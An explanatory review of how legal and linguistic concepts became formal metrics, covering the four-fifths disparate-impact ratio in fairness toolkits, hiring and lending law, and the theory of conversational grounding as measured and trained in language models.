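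Under the guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths may not count as adverse impact if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. The agencies can then look at a longer period or at the same procedure elsewhere. A ratio above four-fifths may still count if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged one group from applying.

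### From rule of thumb to metric

In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues published a definition for computer scientists. A dataset "has disparate impact" if

Pr(*C* = yes | *X* = 0) / Pr(*C* = yes | *X* = 1) ≤ 0.8

Here *C* is the decision, *X* = 1 marks the majority group and *X* = 0 everyone else. This is demographic parity with some tolerance. Watkins and colleagues reconstruct the steps that lead from the guidelines to this formula:

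| In the guidelines | In the metric |
|---|---|
| A low ratio is evidence for certain federal agencies | A low ratio defines disparate impact |
| The decision is about employment | The decision can be about anything, if one outcome is good and the other bad |
| Each race, sex or ethnic group has its own rate | People fall into two groups, on any protected attribute |
| The comparison is with the group that has the highest rate | The comparison is with the majority group |
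| The facts of the case determine the relevant population | The rows of the dataset are the population |

The first step is the most damaging because it removes business necessity, the search for alternatives and the rule's exceptions. The second step depends on which outcome counts as good. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 99% of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.99, but the ratio of rejection rates is 2.

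The change of reference group matters whenever the majority does not have the highest selection rate. Suppose an employer selects 40% of the majority, 60% of one minority and 34% of another. Under the guidelines, each rate is divided by the highest, 60%, so the majority's ratio is 0.67 and the second minority's is 0.57, and both fail. Measured against the majority, the second minority's ratio is 0.85, which passes. If the two minorities are the same size and the analyst merges them to get a two-valued attribute, their joint rate is 47%, which makes minorities look better off than the majority.

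Watkins and colleagues show that an analyst can easily correct the choice of reference group by dividing every group's rate by the highest rate and reporting the lowest result. They still want researchers to stop calling the number "disparate impact", because it still leaves out parts of the law.

The name and the threshold spread through fairness toolkits, which are code packages for checking models for bias. Of seven products that Watkins and colleagues examined in February 2022, six suggested an 80% threshold. IBM's AI Fairness 360, with about 179,000 downloads, called the measure the "disparate impact ratio". Aequitas also applied the threshold to other metrics, such as false positive rates, and gave models that met it a "pass". Audit-AI described 80% as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. The exception was Microsoft's Fairlearn, which reported a "selection rate ratio" with no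 threshold and warned users about the portability trap. It was the most popular, with about 392,000 downloads, so developers found the ratio useful even without the legal label. But at least one data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn borrowed the 80% from IBM's toolkit.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 brought a version of the ratio back into law. It covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, and the city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, three months after issuing its final rules (Mobley and Flanagan, 2023). Employers that use such a tool must have an independent bias audit from the past year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool (Hoodline, 2026).

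The rules require auditors to divide each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, as in 1978. But they set no minimum ratio and don't require the employer to justify a low one or look for an alternative. An employer whose tool selects women at half the rate of men can comply by publishing that ratio and giving the required notices, though it may still face a claim under other laws.

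The city has struggled to enforce even this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The city had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). From outside, these employers look the same as those that use no tool. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Fair Lending Model* that academic studies have also examined employers' compliance with the law and which weaknesses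 might explain its lack of effect.

The law is still in effect, and the city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). By November 2026 the responsible department had more money, more staff and a new research division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools.

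### Federal changes since 2025

Federal policy has moved the other way. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority and suggested that such liability "violates our Constitution". An executive order can't repeal a statute, so the changes have come agency by agency.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises lenders, had already announced in a memo that it would not pursue bias cases on statistical evidence alone. It later removed disparate-impact liability from its regulation on equal credit. Black and colleagues point out that this change does not determine what the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits, and that courts have consistently read the act as covering disparate impact.

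In employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on June 9 that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. The guidelines require a formal validation study from an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact. According to Mondaq, the opinion would instead have agencies presume that common selection procedures are lawful, which would largely reverse the second part of the legal procedure. Husch Blackwell reports that former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court has long treated disparate treatment and disparate impact as compatible, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence no other justice joined.

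The federal personnel office dropped the guidelines from its own regulations on July 31, according to NT Lakis. In its agenda, the EEOC projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review. Ogletree Deakins stresses that such an agenda is only a statement of intent. Title VII still prohibits disparate impact, and workers can still sue under it. If the EEOC, the main agency behind the four-fifths rule, withdraws it, toolkits may still check for the 80% threshold.

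### Fair lending

American lenders have been subject to antidiscrimination law for about fifty years and have used algorithms for most of that time. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators from dozens of organizations to find out what lenders do in practice.

Everyone interviewed at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending unit. Typically, the unit first ranks a model by how directly it affects customers, then reviews the inputs to exclude race and close substitutes for it. If the model is used to approve or price loans, the unit then runs a disparate-impact analysis. It often computes a ratio here too, along with other measures, and checks whether the gap is statistically and practically significant. If the gap is too large by the firm's own standard, the unit looks for a less discriminatory model. Firms that still want to use the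 original often write a memo for the regulator, setting out the test results, the alternatives they found and why they did or didn't adopt them.

The interviewees attributed most of this to examinations. The EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints, but financial regulators can routinely examine lenders they don't suspect of anything. One lawyer said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and worried more about an unpleasant examination than about lawsuits.

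The work varied widely in quality. Most firms searched for alternatives by removing one input at a time and retraining, which several interviewees considered useless for complex models. A few trained thousands of candidates and chose the least discriminatory among those within 1–2% of the best performance. Other firms would accept no loss of performance, and executives could overrule the fair-lending team. One lawyer's firm often skipped the statistical tests when a model used ordinary credit data, because it expected it could justify the result.

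Many lenders also keep racial data away from the people who build models, because they fear using it would count as disparate treatment. An engineer at one firm might learn that a model had failed and had to change, but not see the analysis. Another firm gave its modelers an automatic bias estimator but limited how often they could run it. Someone who ran it 150 times could tune a model against the estimator and in effect recover the racial data.

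The interviewees were describing their own work, the sample included no small lenders, and the interviews took place before the recent federal changes. The interviews are still good evidence that a lender can use a ratio without letting it replace the rest of the procedure.

### Fairness fixes for a model nobody can change

A lender can retrain a model or refuse to use it, but many public institutions buy predictions from a vendor and can only adjust them. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, September 2026) tested what such adjustments achieve in an early warning system, which predicts which students will not finish their program so that advisors can contact them.

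They worked with a public college in Ontario. Since they couldn't experiment on the vendor's model, they trained a replica on half of the college's 168,550 usable records of incoming students and treated it as a black box. They adapted six published methods that change predictions without changing the model, and tested them on 42,138 students whose records they had held back. Each method adjusted for age, gender or residency, one at a time.

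Two of the methods made the gap between domestic and international students wider. The ratios in the last column follow from the study's figures:

| | Domestic students predicted to succeed | International students predicted to succeed | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any fix | 75.6% | 91.6% | 0.83 |
| Reject option | 71.3% | 92.1% | 0.77 |
| Bias mitigation | 75.6% | 95.6% | 0.79 |

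As the researchers had implemented them, both methods assumed that the smaller group was the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group but already had the higher predicted success rate. Under the four-fifths rule, each method would turn a pass into a fail. The 2015 metric would not detect this, because it divides the minority's rate by the majority's and gets 1.29 and 1.26, well above 0.8. The result also depends on which outcome counts as the good one, which isn't obvious here because a flag can bring help or stigma. Before either method was applied, the system flagged 24.4% of domestic students and 8.4% of international students, a ratio of nearly three to one.

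When the researchers instead set the methods to favor the group with the lower predicted success rate, the reject option narrowed the gap from 16.1 to 8.6 points. But it raised the share of struggling domestic students whom the system wrongly predicted to succeed, from 43.8% to 49.9%. The other method changed no predictions.

A third method nearly eliminated the gender gap in true positive rates, reducing it from 3.5 points to 0.3, mostly by predicting success for almost everyone. The system then missed 84% of struggling women, up from 56%, and 73% of struggling men, up from 41%. These students would not appear on an advisor's list. A fourth method brought the groups' predicted success rates close together by flagging about half of all students, far more than advisors could see. The remaining two methods changed little. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for adjustments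 that improve the metrics on a dashboard while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

The exact error rates come from a replica at one college, and the fixes were misdirected partly because of how the researchers adapted the methods. The limits the college faced are more general. It could not change the inputs or the definition of success. It also could not train other models to see whether one did better, which is how the better lenders look for an alternative.

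### The four questions

The ratio keeps the law's comparison of selection rates but omits causation, business necessity and the search for alternatives. The 2015 version also stopped using the group with the highest selection rate as the baseline. Some of the missing parts could be formalized, and lenders that compare thousands of candidate models have already automated much of the search for alternatives. But people still have to decide whether a business reason is good enough and how much performance a firm should give up to reduce a gap.

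The ratio is a valid measure of how far apart two selection rates are, though it is unreliable in small samples. It is a poor measure of unlawful discrimination, because one employer fails with the most even split possible and another passes even though its gap denied 750 women a job.

The ratio also works poorly as a target. Many toolkits include a "disparate impact remover" that transforms the data until the ratio passes, without examining the employer's reasons or alternatives. There is little evidence on how often companies rely on this. The Ontario study tested related metrics and found that a method could nearly equalize one of them while the system missed many more students who needed help.

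The ratio is widely used, but it has changed decisions mainly where someone had the power to ask firms what they had done about a low ratio. In New York, employers only have to publish it, and many apparently haven't. In lending, regular examinations led firms to act on the ratio until a change in federal policy largely ended those examinations.

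## Common ground in conversation and in language processing

Fairness and disparate impact lost parts of their meaning when researchers turned them into formulas. Common ground, by contrast, had a fairly faithful formal version by the mid-1990s, but only small systems used it. Most language-processing researchers came to use the theory's main term, "grounding", for something else.

### From shared presuppositions to joint work

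*Common ground* is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the people in a conversation share and know they share. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker gave an influential account of it in 1978. Speakers take certain things for granted, which Stalnaker called presuppositions, and assume that their listeners do too. The main effect of an assertion is to add its content to the common ground, unless somebody rejects it. If Ann tells Bob that Connie is leaving, both of them can then treat that as background. Speakers can also add to the common ground indirectly. If Ann says "Even Connie has read *Ulysses*", Bob also learns that other people have read the novel and that nobody expected Connie to.

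Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, objected that this account skips the step of checking that Bob has understood Ann. Bob may not be listening. He may hear "She's sleeping" instead of "She's leaving", or think Connie is leaving her husband when Ann meant her job. Ann and Bob then have different ideas of what they share, and later remarks can widen the gap. Bob can't reject a misunderstanding he hasn't noticed, so they need some way to detect it.

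Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford, and several co-authors called this joint checking *grounding*. In their model, a contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the *presentation* phase, the speaker says something for the listener to consider. In the *acceptance* phase, the listener gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded conversation, a man asks how much time Norman gets off. His partner says "pardon", he repeats the question, and the partner replies "oh, only Friday and Monday". This reply answers the question and also gives evidence that the partner understood it. If the partner had said "about six hundred pounds a month", the first man would have known that his question had been misunderstood.

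Clark and Schaefer rank five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence of understanding | Example |
|---|---|
| Continued attention | The listener keeps looking at the speaker and doesn't seem puzzled |
| A relevant next contribution | The listener answers the question |
| Acknowledgment | The listener nods or says "uh huh" |
| Demonstration | The listener paraphrases the speaker |
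| Display | The listener repeats a book's number, "F six two" |

The problem with this is that "uh huh" is also an utterance, so the speaker would have to show that he had understood it, and so on forever. Clark and Schaefer answer that each acceptance needs weaker evidence than the one before. The person who gave the book number said "yes" when he heard it repeated, his partner said "thanks very much", and the exchange ended.

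People cannot reach certainty either. Computer scientists have proved that no number of acknowledgments guarantees perfect mutual belief over an unreliable channel, because the last message might always have been lost. Clark's *grounding criterion* therefore requires only that the parties mutually believe the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The effort this takes depends on the purpose. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) reports that callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number word for word more than 70% of the time, whereas few people would repeat a piece of gossip that way.

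The last part of the theory is Clark's *principle of least collaborative effort*, according to which speaker and listener try to minimize their combined work, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. Giving a rough description quickly and letting the listener help can take less work than planning a perfect one. Older theories assumed instead that a speaker looks for the shortest description that the listener will understand.

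### Naming an odd shape

In *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), eight pairs of Stanford students worked with a screen between partners. Each student had the same 12 cards showing abstract figures from tangram, a Chinese puzzle game. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put their cards in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked, and they repeated the task six times with the cards reshuffled.

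The figures had no established names, so the students had to invent some. One director described a figure as a person who seemed to be carrying something that stuck out to the left and looked like an upside-down hat. The matcher didn't accept this description and offered her own, "The guy that's pointing to the left again?", in a questioning tone that invited the director to accept or reject it. The director said "Yeah, pointing to the left, that's it!" and she said "Okay". In the next round the director called the figure "the guy pointing to the left". The matcher's name for the figure had entered their common ground, although describing the figures was the director's job.

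Most names got shorter with use. Another director began with a figure that "looks like a person who's ice skating", plus a remark about its arms, and by the sixth round said only "The ice skater." The averages show the same change:

| | First round | Sixth round |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | About 1 |
| Figures placed after one simple description and an "okay" | 18% | 84% |
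| Figures for which the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |

Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer found in 1964 that people shorten their descriptions of a figure when they refer to it repeatedly, but only if the listener can speak in return. Practice alone therefore doesn't explain the effect.

Another possible explanation, that speakers give just enough information to pick out the right card from those that remain, cannot fully account for the results. Descriptions did get shorter within each round as the cards ran out. But each round started with 12 cards, so the decline should have been equally steep every time. Instead, descriptions shortened by 4.6 words per position in the first round, 1.0 in the second and 0.4 in the sixth. Once a pair had agreed on a name, the number of cards left mattered much less.

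This was a small experiment with students and deliberately strange shapes. It is also less clear whose effort people minimize. Davies (2006) coded how much effort speakers put into their utterances in a set of dialogues, and found more support for a principle of least *individual* effort than for one of least collaborative effort. The falling word counts fit either principle, since a short agreed name saves work for both people. The evidence that speakers depend on their listeners' responses is better than the evidence that they minimize joint effort.

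### How the medium changes the cost

Clark and Brennan list eight features of a medium that affect grounding. Face-to-face conversation has six of them: people share their surroundings, see each other, hear each other, receive words as the other person produces them, can both signal at once, and keep their turns in order. Email has only the other two, which let people reread messages and revise their own before sending them.

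These features determine how much effort or disruption each technique involves. A well-timed "okay" takes almost no effort in speech, but when two people are typing, it may interrupt the other person. Changing speakers also takes a lot of effort in writing, so people try to do more in each turn. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan notes that people who use email, faxes and letters tend to ground larger installments than people who talk.

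Traum, in *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, compares a study of spoken planning dialogues with one in which people typed messages and shared a whiteboard in a virtual world. More than 93% of substantive turns in the spoken dialogues drew some grounding response from the partner, compared with only 41% of communications in the virtual world. The second group was solving a mystery, so the task may account for some of the gap. But a note on a whiteboard also stays in view, so people have less reason to confirm it. A low rate of acknowledgments therefore does not by itself show that people have failed to understand each other.

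### A version that a computer could run

Clark and Schaefer's two phases are easier to identify after a conversation than during one. Suppose someone says "Move the boxcar to Corning", then "and load it with oranges", and the partner says "ok". Traum points out that Clark and Schaefer would count this as one contribution. If the partner also says "ok" after the first half, they would count two. A program that has received only the first half can't determine which case applies, but it has to select its next action.

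In the early 1990s, Traum and colleagues replaced the phases with seven *grounding acts*, which a program can identify one utterance at a time. A person can start a new unit of content, continue it, acknowledge it, repair it, ask for a repair, ask for an acknowledgment, or cancel it. Each act moves the unit from one state to another. "Move the boxcar to Corning" opens a unit that is waiting for an acknowledgment. If the partner says "ok", the unit is grounded. If the partner asks "To where?", the speaker must repair the unit and the partner must then acknowledge it. The label "grounded" is provisional, because either person can still repair a recent unit.

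A dialogue system that used this model had to track each unit's content, who had started it, its state and who had to act next. The model ran in a planning agent built by the TRAINS project, whose dialogues were about moving freight by rail.

Keeping track of the state is simple, but recognizing the acts is difficult. If the partner repeats "Corning", that could be an acknowledgment, a correction or a question, and each leads to a different state. To tell them apart, a program has to work out what the partner meant. Programs of the time could do that only within a narrow subject, with hand-written rules, which is probably the main reason these systems stayed small. Traum also acknowledged that the model allowed no degrees of understanding, covered only two people and suited speech better than other media.

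Traum and colleagues later tried to add the grounding criterion and the costs of the medium. They estimated how useful it is to perform an act *a* in order to ground some content *c*:

*U*(*a*, *c*) = *K*(*c*) × [*G*(*c*, *a*) − *G*(*c*)] / *C*(*a*)

Here *K* is the grounding criterion for the content, *G*(*c*) is how well grounded it is already, *G*(*c*, *a*) is how well grounded it would be after the act, and *C* is the time and effort the act takes, including any repairs it might lead to. Reading back a telephone number scores well because the digits matter, they are easy to mishear and it takes a few seconds. Confirming a note on a shared whiteboard scores badly because both people can already see it, so the term in brackets is close to zero. The formula keeps more of Clark's theory than the seven acts do. But, as Traum admitted, nobody had a satisfactory scale for *G*, so a program could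 not simply calculate the answer.

### How "grounding" came to mean a link to data

Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, now use "grounding" much more loosely. In *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP*, Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) found that researchers apply the term to almost any link between text and data or something other than text, such as an image.

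They distinguish static from dynamic grounding. Suppose a user asks a program about the weather in Portland. In *static* grounding, the program looks up the answer in a database and reports it. This assumes that the database is correct and the question is clear, so the program may accurately report the forecast for Portland, Oregon, to someone who is packing for Maine. In *dynamic* grounding, the program first asks which Portland the user means, or states its assumption and waits for a correction. The program and the user repeat this step until they agree, and only then does the program look up the answer and report it.

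Chandu and colleagues surveyed papers from 1980 to 2020 that used the term "grounding" in the title or abstract. They recorded whether each paper introduced a new task or dataset, what kind of data and techniques it used, and whether it covered more than one language. New datasets had multiplied in the last decade of that period, especially for images, but there was no similar rise for conversations or for robots and other agents that act in an environment. The most popular technique was fusion, which combines a program's representations of different kinds of data, such as a sentence and a picture. Very few papers covered more than one language. The tasks ranged from producing sports commentary to comparing concepts by smell.

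Chandu and colleagues found in their survey that existing datasets hardly covered dynamic grounding, and they urged the field to make it a priority. The survey is good evidence of how researchers use the word "grounding", but weaker evidence that they neglected the problem, because a search for the word can miss papers that study clarifying questions without using it.

Even Chandu and colleagues, who tried to return to Clark's theory, changed it. They adopt the eight features of a medium from Clark and Brennan but redefine several of them. Clark and Brennan use *visibility* to mean that two people can see each other, which matters because a speaker can notice a nod or a puzzled look. Chandu and colleagues use it to mean that the program or the person can see the data, so a collection of captioned photographs has visibility even though it involves no conversation.

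In current AI products, "grounded" usually has a narrower meaning. An answer is grounded if it rests on documents the system has retrieved, such as web pages or a company's files. This is close to what *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) calls *epistemic* grounding, a link between language and stored information. Epistemic grounding predates today's chatbots. In the 1970s, the medical program MYCIN matched a patient's symptoms against stored facts and rules about blood infections.

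### A distorted concept or two separate problems

One reading of this history is that computer scientists reduced a theory about cooperation between people to looking things up. The static version supports this reading, since it treats the database as the common ground even though a user who has never seen the database doesn't share it in Stalnaker's sense or Clark's. Bajaj, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding from an AI and Cognitive Science Lens*, also complain that without a clear definition of grounding, nobody can tell real progress from adjustments to a particular task.

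But the linking sense of "grounding" has a separate origin. In 1990, a year after *Contributing to Discourse* appeared, Stevan Harnad described the "symbol grounding problem", which is how a system's symbols could ever connect to things in the world. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, in which each string of symbols leads only to more symbols. Researchers who link words to pictures are working on a version of this problem, so their usage need not come from misreading Clark. Cognitive scientists use the word in both senses, although Chandu and colleagues contrast their usage with that of language processing.

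The history therefore fits the second reading better, in which one word came to cover two legitimate problems. Coelho Mollo and Millière count five senses and separate the *communicative* one, which is Clark's, from the *epistemic* one. The two problems are related, because people can connect the same word to different things and may have to talk to find out. But solving one doesn't solve the other. The Portland forecast is fully grounded in the database but useless to the user. Two people can also understand each other perfectly and agree on something false, and further clarification won't correct the error unless one of them checks a source. The first reading is right on a narrower point, that when a developer tests only whether the documents support an answer and calls the result "grounded", it is easy to assume that somebody has also checked whether the system understood the question.

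### The four questions before chat models

By 2020, more of the theory survived in Traum's model than in static grounding, which kept none of the joint work between the two parties. Traum's model had counterparts for presentation, acceptance and repair, and it required both parties to take part. However, it dropped the different strengths of evidence and reduced the grounding criterion to a choice about which content needed an acknowledgment.

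Traum noted that mutual belief is very hard to test. The results of an experiment that seems to show it can often be explained by one person understanding the other, without mutual belief. A program's record that a unit was "grounded" was a plausible inference from what people said, but researchers had no independent measure to compare it with. Tests of static grounding were more valid as measures of whether a program could link text to data, but they didn't measure common ground.

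There is little evidence from this period on what happens when developers optimize for grounding acts, but one of Traum's examples suggests a risk. To continue, personal computer users had to click "okay" on messages they couldn't understand. The click looks like an acknowledgment, but it shows only that the user wanted to continue.

In practice, the linking sense became dominant. It had the datasets and benchmarks, while systems that tracked common ground remained research projects on narrow tasks.

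## Measuring and training common ground in language models

Traum's systems stayed small mainly because they needed hand-written rules to tell an acknowledgment from a correction. Chat models can label most such utterances correctly without those rules, and can ask a clarifying question about almost anything. Researchers have since measured how often models ask such questions, rewarded them based on how the rest of the conversation goes, given them joint tasks with people, and tested whether they remember what a user agreed to.

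### Counting grounding acts

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three kinds of grounding act: clarifying questions, acknowledgments such as "I see", and follow-up questions, which ask for more about something already understood. They took 300 written conversations in which one person was giving emotional support, teaching English or asking for a charity donation. At each of that person's turns, they had GPT-3.5 write the next message based on the conversation so far. In one lesson, a student says she is the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asks whether she means a head girl, while GPT-3.5 congratulates her and remarks on the responsibility.

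On average, the model's messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a grounding act, but the gap varied widely. In the English lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 11.6% of its messages and teachers in 12.0% of theirs, while in the donation requests the figures were 1.7% for GPT-3.5 and 8.2% for people. GPT-3.5 asked almost no clarifying questions in any setting, but people also asked few (3.8% of turns in the lessons and 0.3% in the donation requests).

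A model could close the gap by ending every message with a question, which would be irritating. Shaikh and colleagues therefore report two numbers. The *base rate* is the share of messages that contain a given act. *Cohen's kappa* measures whether the model and the person perform the act at the same points in the conversation:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

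Kappa is 0 when two parties agree no more often than chance, and 1 when they always agree. People don't always agree with each other about when to ask questions either. In the emotional-support conversations, kappa between two people was 0.36 for follow-up questions.

When the researchers prompted GPT-3.5 to ask more questions and acknowledge feelings, follow-up questions rose from 11% of its emotional-support messages to 42%, compared with 28% for people, but kappa rose only from 0.12 to 0.26. These figures imply that in 100 turns the prompted model asked at about 18 of the 28 points where the person had asked, and at 24 of the 72 where the person had not. With a kappa of 0.36, two people who each asked 28 times would ask at the same point about 15 times. So the model found at least as many of the right moments as a second person would have, but it also asked many unnecessary questions.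 The prompt did not help with clarifying questions, for which kappa fell slightly below zero.

Shaikh and colleagues also conclude that preference optimization, which trains a model to produce the answers people or other models prefer, erodes grounding. They first trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to imitate sample conversations, and then optimized it on pairs of better and worse answers. Their results for emotional support are mixed:

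| | People | After imitation | After preference optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions, share of messages | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgments, share of messages | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifying questions, share of messages | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Kappa for follow-up questions | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Kappa for acknowledgments | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Kappa for clarifying questions | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

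Follow-up questions became rarer, but acknowledgments rose well above the human rate and clarifying questions roughly doubled from almost nothing. Kappa fell for all three acts, though each drop is within the margin of error. Ten snapshots of the model during training give better evidence, since more preference optimization went with lower kappa for every act (correlations of −0.70 to −0.89). In a separate family of models trained on human feedback, the acts became 7% or 12% rarer on average, depending on the training method, and kappa fell by about 40%. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that preference optimization made these 2023 models worse at choosing when to perform grounding acts, although it did not always make the acts rarer.

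The training data may explain this. In the preference dataset used for Mistral, 18.4% of the rejected answers contained a question, compared with 13.8% of the preferred ones.

Real conversations show a similar gap. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to label logs of people using ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users clarified in 6% of their turns and the assistants in 2%. Users also asked about sixteen times as many follow-up questions as the assistants.

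These ratios compare users with assistants, whose roles differ. In MultiWOZ, a collection of task-oriented dialogues in which a person plays the assistant, the human assistants also clarified in 2% of their turns. The low rate may therefore come more from the assistant's role than from the model, although the tasks in MultiWOZ are simpler. Roles explain much less of the gap in follow-up questions, since human users asked only 1.7 times as many as human assistants. Language models gave users more than they asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Long turns are normal in writing, but users corrected the models in 18% of their turns and human assistants in 3%, so the long answers often missed what users wanted.

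The same researchers built a benchmark, also called Rifts, from 1,740 opening prompts in the ChatGPT logs. They trained a small model to predict, from the prompt alone, whether the user would go on to correct the assistant, clarify something, build on the answer or do none of these, and selected the prompts with the most confident predictions. To pass, an assistant has to ask the right kind of question in the first three cases and answer without asking one in the last. Seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed and 2% of the time otherwise.

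A low score on Rifts is informative only to the extent that those predictions are accurate. One of the prompts that supposedly calls for a clarifying question is "What causes tailbone pain?", and many people who ask that would be happy with a list of causes. Shaikh and colleagues raised a small Llama model's score to 54% by using a similar predictor to signal when the model should ask for clarification. But predictors of this kind had also selected the test prompts, so part of the gain may only reflect the similarity between the predictors.

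### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

People who rate single replies have little reason to prefer a question to an answer. As *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) puts it, a label on one reply can't credit a question for what its answer enables. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, therefore reward a reply for how well the whole conversation turns out. If *h* is the conversation so far, *m* the reply, *f* the turns that follow and *g* the user's goal, the reward is

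reward(*m*) = average over possible *f* of *R*(*h*, *m*, *f*, *g*)

The score *R* is the sum of task success, a length penalty, and another language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. The length penalty covers what the user reads and writes, so it roughly implements Clark's idea that the parties to a conversation minimize their combined effort.

Because training can't pause to ask thousands of people how they would have replied, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini play the user. They gave it the user's goal, and it continued the conversation for a turn or two after each candidate reply, imitating the user's writing style. In one case, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One reply provides code that also strips out punctuation and common words, which the user didn't want. The other asks about these choices first. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred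 the code. A test of immediate success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. When the reward included two or three later turns, the question scored clearly higher.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B this way and compared it with the same model prompted to ask questions. Training improved task performance by 18.5% on average, but from a low base. The trained model solved 13% of coding problems, up from 11% for the prompted model, and 16.5% of math problems, up from 12.5%. Engagement rose by 46%, which is less informative because a language model's rating of engagement was part of the reward.

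The human study is better evidence. Wu and colleagues asked 201 people to write a document over at least eight turns with the original model, the same model prompted to ask questions, or the trained model. Users of the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than users of the original. Prompting the model to ask questions made people slower, and one complained that it asked the same things over and over. The trained model had a milder form of this problem. One user said it had "asked me to repeat information I had already given it", which means the model had the information but failed to treat it as shared.

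After training the model on coding conversations, Wu and colleagues also tested it on ambiguous and unambiguous questions about texts. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% before training, but it also failed to answer 28% of the unambiguous ones directly, up from 10%. The gap between the two rates grew from about 7 points to 25, so the model learned something about when to ask, in addition to asking more often. The simulated users had a fixed goal, so the experiment did not test how well this works with users who change their minds.

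### Joint tasks

A conversation can go well without much common ground if the user works harder. Joint tasks make this easier to detect because the partners have different information and can succeed only by exchanging it.

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) reports a study in which 40 people each solved four puzzles with GPT-4.1 after a practice round. One partner, the Helper, could see a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, had to find those pieces among 24 and place them correctly. The same pieces came up in every puzzle, so a pair could agree on names for them and save effort later. In half the pairs, the Helper also received a picture of the Worker's board.

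The shared view helped, as it does when both partners are people. Pairs with it completed significantly more puzzles correctly. Accuracy did not improve over the four puzzles in either condition, although the theory of grounding predicts that it should, since the pairs had time to develop shared names. Pairs without a shared view also asked for and made fewer clarifications and repairs than pairs with one. In earlier experiments, human pairs who couldn't see each other's work talked more to make up for it.

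The transcripts explain some of this. When a participant without a shared view asked GPT-4.1 "is that right?", the model said it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece. In another session, a participant told it to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then had to give the same instruction when the piece came up in the next puzzle. Some people adopted identifiers such as "ID16", which the model had introduced from its own code, so this apparent shared convention came entirely from humans adapting to the model.

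Only ten people took part in each combination of role and view, so the study could have missed a modest learning effect. It also had no human pairs for comparison. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, January 2026) included human pairs. It adapted Clark's card-matching task, using pictures of 12 baskets instead of tangram figures and typed messages instead of speech. The model was GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off to keep the conversation moving.

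| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change per round, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | About 80% | +4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | About 85% | −15.3 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | Lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) |

Human pairs became more accurate while using fewer words. Pairs of models started with about three times as many words and never reduced that number. As a matcher, GPT-5.2 typically repeated the director's whole description back, when a person would have typed "got it". As a director, it sometimes added new details to a description that had already worked, or went through the baskets in the wrong order. Getting the order wrong is a failure to keep track of the task, so a lack of common ground doesn't explain all of the model pairs' drop in accuracy.

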